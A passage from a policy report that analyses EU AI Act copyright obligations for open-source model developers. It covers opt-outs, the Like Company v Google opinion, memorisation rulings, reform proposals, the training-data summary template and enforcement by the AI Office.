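The developers in the study would also like a safe harbour that protects anyone who follows a uniform opt-out standard in good faith, and documents it, from copyright claims. This would be fair to a developer who misses an ambiguous sentence in a website's terms, but less fair to an author whose work the developer copied from a site she doesn't control, because she would lose her claim without having been able to opt out there. A safe harbour would be easier to justify if it also required developers to remove a work from future training once its author complains.

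### Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice is considering its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the use of its news articles in the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave his opinion that the text and data mining exception in Article 4 generally permits training, according to the Court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026).

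This favours developers, but they may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as shadow libraries, as Cornelißen reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). This condition is stricter than the Code, which excludes only sites that an authority has recognised as infringing. Developers must also honour opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as an opt-out, and even a reservation in a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

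A German appeal court took a similar approach in the dispute over LAION's dataset. The lower court had suggested that a reservation in ordinary language was enough if technology could detect it. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, the appeal court held that machines must be able to interpret the reservation, and that the claimant had not shown this was possible in 2021. Software has since become much better at reading terms of use. If validity depends on what crawlers can interpret, developers may soon have to honour reservations that they could safely have missed in 2021, however much computing that takes.

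However, the opinion may not lead to a ruling on training. Szpunar advised the Court to declare the questions about training inadmissible because they are hypothetical. There is no evidence that Google trained on Like Company's articles. The publisher also relies on a special right for press publishers rather than on copyright, as Rijo notes in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (2026). That right covers only "online use", which in Szpunar's view does not include training. He answered the questions anyway, but warns in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on them are provisional.

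The judges have started deliberating, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks the case, lists no judgment. If the judges follow Szpunar on admissibility, developers will be able to cite his opinion but will have no binding answer, and the legal basis for PLLUM and SOOFI will remain as uncertain as it is now.

### Models trained outside the EU

Under recital 106 of the Act, a provider that places a model on the EU market needs a copyright policy, wherever it trained the model. The aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere.

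Besides Creative Commons's worry about exporting the EU's rules, there is a legal objection. Copyright is territorial, so a developer who copies works in the United States needs a defence under American law, not an exception under EU law. If EU copyright law does not govern that copying, a policy to comply with EU copyright law arguably need not cover it. A recital also cannot create a duty by itself, although it can help to interpret an article.

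The best argument for applying Article 53 to models trained abroad is that the article regulates access to the European market. The EU can require a copyright policy as a condition of supplying a model there without treating the foreign training as an infringement. If the duty covered only training in the EU, a provider could avoid it by renting computers abroad. Szpunar also considers whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU, but he calls the question hypothetical, so the case is unlikely to settle it.

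Open-source developers will find the rule harder to avoid than companies that sell access to their models. Those companies can refuse European customers, but a model in a public repository is available in Europe as soon as it is published.

### Memorised lyrics

Scholars disagree about whether training a model legally counts as reproducing works. Bonadio argues in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026) that training as such does not, because it encodes statistical patterns rather than fixing the protected expression. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that it may.

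On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, Germany's music collecting society, which had sued OpenAI over song lyrics that its models could reproduce. The court treated the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model and held that the text and data mining exception did not cover them. Hannes Snellman discusses the ruling under the heading of memorisation "beyond text and data mining".

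TildeOpen's test suggests that Bonadio is right about most of what a model learns, but not about texts that appear many times in its training data. For those texts, the Munich court's view is more convincing, because if a simple prompt makes the model output the lyrics, storing them as numbers makes little practical difference.

The ruling creates more legal risk for open-source developers than for OpenAI. If a model's weights contain a copy of a song, anyone who publishes the weights also distributes the song, which the copyright exceptions do not permit. Everyone who downloads the weights makes another copy. A filter on the model's answers would not help, because the copy would still be in the weights.

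Removing duplicates from the training data and limiting repetition both help to reduce memorisation. Apertus's developers also used a training objective that skips some of the tokens in each passage, so that the model does not learn it word for word. One of the consortia in the interview study is therefore too pessimistic in assuming that nobody knows for certain whether models memorise their training data, and that no training method reduces memorisation. It is harder to check whether these methods have worked. A tool from the Allen Institute compares a model's output with its training data, but it would need a database of opted-out works to find them, and none exists.

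### Proposals for reform

The European Commission is now consulting on copyright and AI. It wants creators to earn more and AI developers to get easier access to protected works. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) points out that these aims are in tension. The consultation changes nothing for open-source developers yet, but some possible outcomes would affect them.

Compulsory licensing would be the hardest option for open-source providers. OpenEuroLLM, for example, has no budget for licences. The European Parliament is exploring compulsory licensing, according to the think tank CEPA, while the Commission's Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen maintains that the existing exception covers training. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* in Like Company warns of a "licensing economy" in which multinationals from outside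 Europe offer AI as a service, without solving the problems of consent and fair payment.

Drabczyk and Tarkowski recommend keeping and clarifying the exceptions. Under their proposal, EU law would confirm that research organisations can publish open weights under Article 3, even for commercial use, and would allow them to share training datasets for research. PLLUM would then not legally have to check opt-outs. Rightsholders would have good reason to object, because a company could build a product on an open model whose developers had lawfully ignored rightsholders' opt-outs.

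Open Future's own proposal, published on 10 November 2026, tries to answer that objection by compensating rightsholders. Companies that sell access to AI models in the EU would pay a percentage of the revenue into a fund, wherever they had trained the models. In return, rightsholders could no longer opt publicly available works out of training. Most of the fund would go to creators and other rightsholders through collecting societies, and a fixed share would go to libraries, archives, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. The scheme would not cover works behind a paywall.

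Developing and releasing an open-source model would require no payment, which would be due only when someone supplied the model commercially, for example by selling access to a hosted copy. This would greatly help a developer like Tilde, which would no longer have to worry about whether Common Crawl had missed an opt-out.

Authors would give up more. A writer who objects to AI training on principle would have to put her work behind a paywall or another access control, but many writers need their work to be freely available to find readers. AI companies would gain from the end of opt-outs, and Open Future consulted two of them, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, among others, in developing the proposal.

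The payment, which authors could not waive under Open Future's plan, would also need careful drafting. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press release No 168/26* (2026), Szpunar's opinion on a similar Belgian scheme for streaming and content-sharing services accepted in principle that a law can separate the right to payment from the right to authorise use, but insisted that rightsholders must remain able to authorise use for free. That ability matters to people who publish under open licences. Open Future also leaves undecided where to draw the line for open models. A bank that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers does not buy access from anyone, so unless the law treats the bank's use as a commercial supply, authors whose work trained the model would receive nothing from that use.

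## The public summary, and enforcement of both duties

Providers publish the summary by filling in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which came out on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. The form has three parts, on general information, data sources and data processing. It covers every stage of training, from initial training on raw text to fine-tuning, but not documents that a finished model only looks up while answering a question.

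### General information

The provider identifies itself and the model, says when it placed the model on the EU market and when it last collected data, and describes the languages and types of content. It also ticks a size range for each type of data. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. TildeOpen falls in the middle range, which spans a factor of ten thousand, while SmolLM3 and Apertus are above it. Providers do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources.

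### Data sources

The amount of detail depends on where the data came from:

| Source | What the provider must disclose | What it may keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, general description of the rest | Names of the smaller ones |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | That licences exist, and for which types of data | The licensors and the works |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
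| The provider's own web crawl | Names, purpose and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, kinds of website, largest domains | Smaller domains, individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether prompts or other services supplied data, and which services | The amount and the content |
| Synthetic data | Any general-purpose models on the market that generated it, and information about other models used | The generated data |
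| Other sources, such as material the provider digitised | A description in prose | Individual works |

The Commission requires providers to disclose little about licensed data, on the grounds that the rightsholders are parties to the contracts. A publisher that signs a licence is a party to it, but an author whose collecting society signed one may know nothing about it.

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type used for training. For a developer with 2 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 60 billion tokens. A novel is perhaps 150,000 tokens long, so the developer could describe a collection of 400,000 novels in general terms without naming it. Providers may not split a dataset to get below the threshold.

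The provider must rank the domains it crawled by how much content it took from each and list the top 10%, so a provider that scraped 200,000 domains lists 20,000. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% "or 1 000 internet domain names, whichever is lower". The 1,000-domain cap applies above 20,000 domains, so a small firm that scraped 200,000 lists 1,000, and one that scraped 5,000 lists 250.

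Ranking by size suits publishers better than individual authors, because a newspaper's archive will probably be near the top but a poet's own website won't. The list also gives only domain names, such as "example.com", so someone who writes on a large blogging platform can learn that the provider scraped the platform, but not whether it took her posts.

Many open-source developers don't have to list any domains, because the rule covers only crawling by the provider or on its behalf, and the form treats Common Crawl snapshots as public datasets. A developer in Tilde's position therefore names and links the large datasets it used and explains in general terms how it selected parts of them. These links can be more useful than a list of domains, because anyone may download a public dataset and search it. But few authors can search datasets that large, and finding a book in one doesn't prove that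 the developer kept it after filtering.

### Data processing

The last part of the form connects the summary to the copyright policy. The provider states whether it has signed the Code of Practice and describes how it honoured opt-outs before and during data collection. If it obtained datasets from others, the description should include the opt-out signals those others honoured. The European Copyright Society had asked for much the same in January 2025.

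Providers may keep their copyright policy private, so the public summary may be all that the public sees of it. Because of the summary, developers who left dataset compilers to handle opt-outs now have to find out what the compilers did.

Providers must also describe how they avoided or removed illegal content, for instance with blacklists, keywords or automated classifiers. They need not detail their internal practices.

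### Publication and updates

The provider must publish the summary by the time it places the model on the EU market, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If it later trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data requires a significant change to it.

Several models can share a summary if its content would be identical for all of them. If a new version of an existing model uses additional data, its summary needs to cover only that data and link to the original summary. For models that were on the market before August 2025, the provider may leave gaps if the information is missing or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, but it must disclose and justify them. This will help volunteer projects that kept poor records.

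### The dispute over detail

The Commission received more than 430 responses to its 2024 consultation, and 111 stakeholders commented on its later plans for the template. Open Future and Mozilla published a blueprint for the summary in 2024 and wanted more disclosure. Creative Commons had opposed lists of individual works since the negotiations on the Act. In a joint statement in July 2025, rightsholders made clear that they wanted far more than the Commission had given them.

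The European Commission answers that the Act requires only a summary, and that a list of specific works would go beyond the law. Providers may disclose more. If the summary doesn't list a domain, the Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped it and used protected works from it.

The Commission is right that a summary need not list individual works. But that doesn't justify letting a provider list only a tenth of the domains it took data from, since even a complete list of domains would name no works. Trade secrecy is the better justification, because a full list would help competitors copy the provider's choice of sources.

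Answering authors' requests would avoid that problem, because an answer about one website reveals almost nothing to a competitor. But the Commission only recommends answering, and a provider that fears a lawsuit has an obvious reason not to. A binding duty to answer would help authors more than a longer list, and an open-source developer that kept a list of domains could comply with little effort. Developers who rely on Article 4 may have to delete the works they copied, but they could keep the list of domain names because it contains no works. The duty would also have to cover public datasets, since the recommendation refers only to what the provider itself scraped.

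Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that disclosing the contents of datasets will not make companies accountable as long as the practices, standards and reasons behind them stay hidden. The Commission deliberately protects these, treating the precise way providers curate their data as confidential. This is a serious loss for researchers who study bias, but less so for an author, who first wants to know whether the developer used her work at all.

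### The first summaries

Few providers published a summary in the first months. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched the web, model repositories and companies' legal pages in January 2026. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many large providers had released updated models by then. They found four labelled summaries, for SmolLM3, Apertus, the Polish model Bielik and the image generator Bria, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

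They assessed each document with 242 metrics, such as whether the provider had given its name and, separately, its contact details. A document earned a full point, half a point or nothing on each metric, and important metrics carried more weight. The transparency score covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score covers how easily readers can access and understand the information.

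| Model | Transparency | Usefulness | Open source under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.9% | 97.1% | Yes |
| Bielik v3 11B | 88.0% | 71.1% | Probably |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0% | 94.7% | No |
| SmolLM3 | 82.5% | 86.0% | Yes |
| Phi-4 | 33.3% | 24.5% | Probably |

The last column is not part of the study. Bielik (Apache 2.0) and Phi-4 (MIT) have permissive licences, while Bria's weights are free only for non-commercial use.

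Microsoft's document omitted whole sections. When asked whether it had used public data, the company replied that it follows all laws on personal information. But the low score is not evidence of a breach. Microsoft never labelled the document a public summary, and it has until August 2027 to publish one because it released Phi-4 before August 2025.

Bielik might not have needed a summary, because it is a modified version of a Mistral model. If nobody can estimate the original model's training compute, the developers of an 11-billion-parameter modified model become providers only after training it on about 505 billion tokens.

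The scores reflect how carefully a provider filled in the form more than how much an author can learn from it. Bria trained only on licensed data, and the form requires very little detail about such data. The providers of SmolLM3 and Apertus apparently reported no crawling of their own, so they could skip the most demanding questions and score 100% for transparency in the crawling section. Bielik's provider had to answer those questions and lost points on them. The scoring also treats optional fields as mandatory, so a provider can meet its legal duty and still score well below 100%.

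One evaluator scored each document and a second verified the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but a verifier who sees the first evaluator's scores is less likely to disagree than one who scores the documents independently. Mozilla, which had campaigned for more disclosure, funded the study. Neither point casts much doubt on the main finding that a few small developers had done what the six large companies had not.

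The study also found no standard place where providers publish summaries, and recommended a central portal run by the AI Office. Without one, it is hard to tell which providers have published summaries since the study. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that by late August 2026 many providers had disclosed only sparse information or none.

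### Mentions of the Act on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest platform for sharing AI models, so it is a natural place to look for signs of compliance. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than 4.2 million repository cards, the pages where developers describe their uploads. The cards dated from September 2026, after the Commission gained its power to impose fines. Two people checked each match by hand. Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033%, mentioned the Act in a relevant way.

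More than half of the cards belong to datasets and demonstration apps. Among models alone, 1,012 of about 2 million cards (0.05%) mention the Act. Most of these mentions are short statements that the model complies or that users are responsible for complying.

These figures can't measure non-compliance. Most models on the platform are probably too small to count as general-purpose models, or are ordinary fine-tuned versions whose developers are not providers. Others came out before August 2025, and their providers have until 2027 to comply. A developer can also comply without mentioning the Act on the model card. For example, Apertus's summary is a separate PDF, and SmolLM3's is a separate web page. The search covered only cards in English.

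Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that a missing mention doesn't imply a breach, but still call for immediate action to close a "large gap" in documented compliance. Their data doesn't support that urgency. They suggest that developers may be relying on the open-source exemption, which would explain missing technical documentation but not missing summaries.

Their practical proposal is better. They want platforms to check automatically whether a repository needs compliance documents and to offer templates for them. A check based on parameter count, training tokens and release date could give many developers a provisional answer in seconds.

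Some developers are confused about the rules. One model card presents the threshold of 10^23 operations as part of the Act, though it comes from the non-binding Guidelines. The owners of the image generator Stable Diffusion announced that they had deprecated versions 2.0 and 2.1, partly to prepare for the Act. Withdrawing an old open model may be easier than reconstructing what data it was trained on.

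### Fines and information requests

The European Commission (2026) confirmed in July that the AI Office supervises and enforces both copyright duties. The Commission can demand information, obtain access to models and order corrective measures. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Because 3% of turnover exceeds €15 million only when turnover is above €500 million, the maximum for nearly every open-source developer, including one with no income, is €15 million. A fine close to that amount would force most of them to shut down, so corrective measures are a more realistic way to enforce the duties against small projects.

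Because the AI Office doesn't check individual works, an author who believes that a developer copied her book still has to go to court or try mediation.

Authors may also find it unclear where to report a missing summary. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced three channels. The public can complain about providers of AI systems, people who work with model providers can report breaches as whistleblowers, and companies that build on a model can report its provider. None of these descriptions clearly covers an author who wants to complain about a model's provider.

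The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some concerned the security of the most advanced models, and more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers who had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

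A request may lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for failing to answer. A separate regulation, the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (available from the Future of Life Institute), governs proceedings that may end in a fine and allows companies to see the file and respond to preliminary findings.

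The Commission has not named the companies, so it is not publicly known whether any open-source provider received a request. An open-source licence would not have exempted a provider, because both of Virkkunen's reasons for contacting a developer concern duties that also apply to open-source providers. Euractiv asked Meta and Mistral, which both release open-weight models, whether they had heard from the Commission, but neither replied immediately.

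### Providers without a representative

The exemption makes the copyright duties harder to enforce against providers outside the EU. A Chinese company that releases an open-source model in the EU has both duties, but it needn't appoint an EU representative unless the model carries systemic risk. A representative gives the AI Office someone inside the EU to contact. Without one, the Commission has to write to a company that may have no office, staff or assets in the EU, and may be unable to collect a fine.

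A provider that publishes its summary largely solves this problem, because the form requires its contact details. But Bria's summary gave contact details only for the company's representative, not for the company itself. If an exempt provider made the same mistake, its summary would contain no contact details at all.

Enforcement is harder against a provider that publishes no summary. The Commission can still write to it, and Virkkunen said that the companies contacted in August were located across the world. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model. That power is a real threat to a company that sells access to its models in Europe, but it has little force against a developer that only publishes weights, because removing the official copy from a repository leaves all the others in circulation.

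Commercial pressure may work better. European companies that build on a model can ask its developer for the summary and report the developer if it refuses. They have reason to, because a developer that ignores its simplest duty may also have ignored copyright holders' opt-outs.

Requiring every foreign provider to appoint a representative would be excessive. It would burden projects like Apertus, whose developers are easy to reach and have published the best summary so far, and a company that already ignores the summary duty could ignore this one too. It would be fairer to remove this part of the exemption only from providers that fail to publish a summary or to answer the AI Office. This would require amending Article 54.
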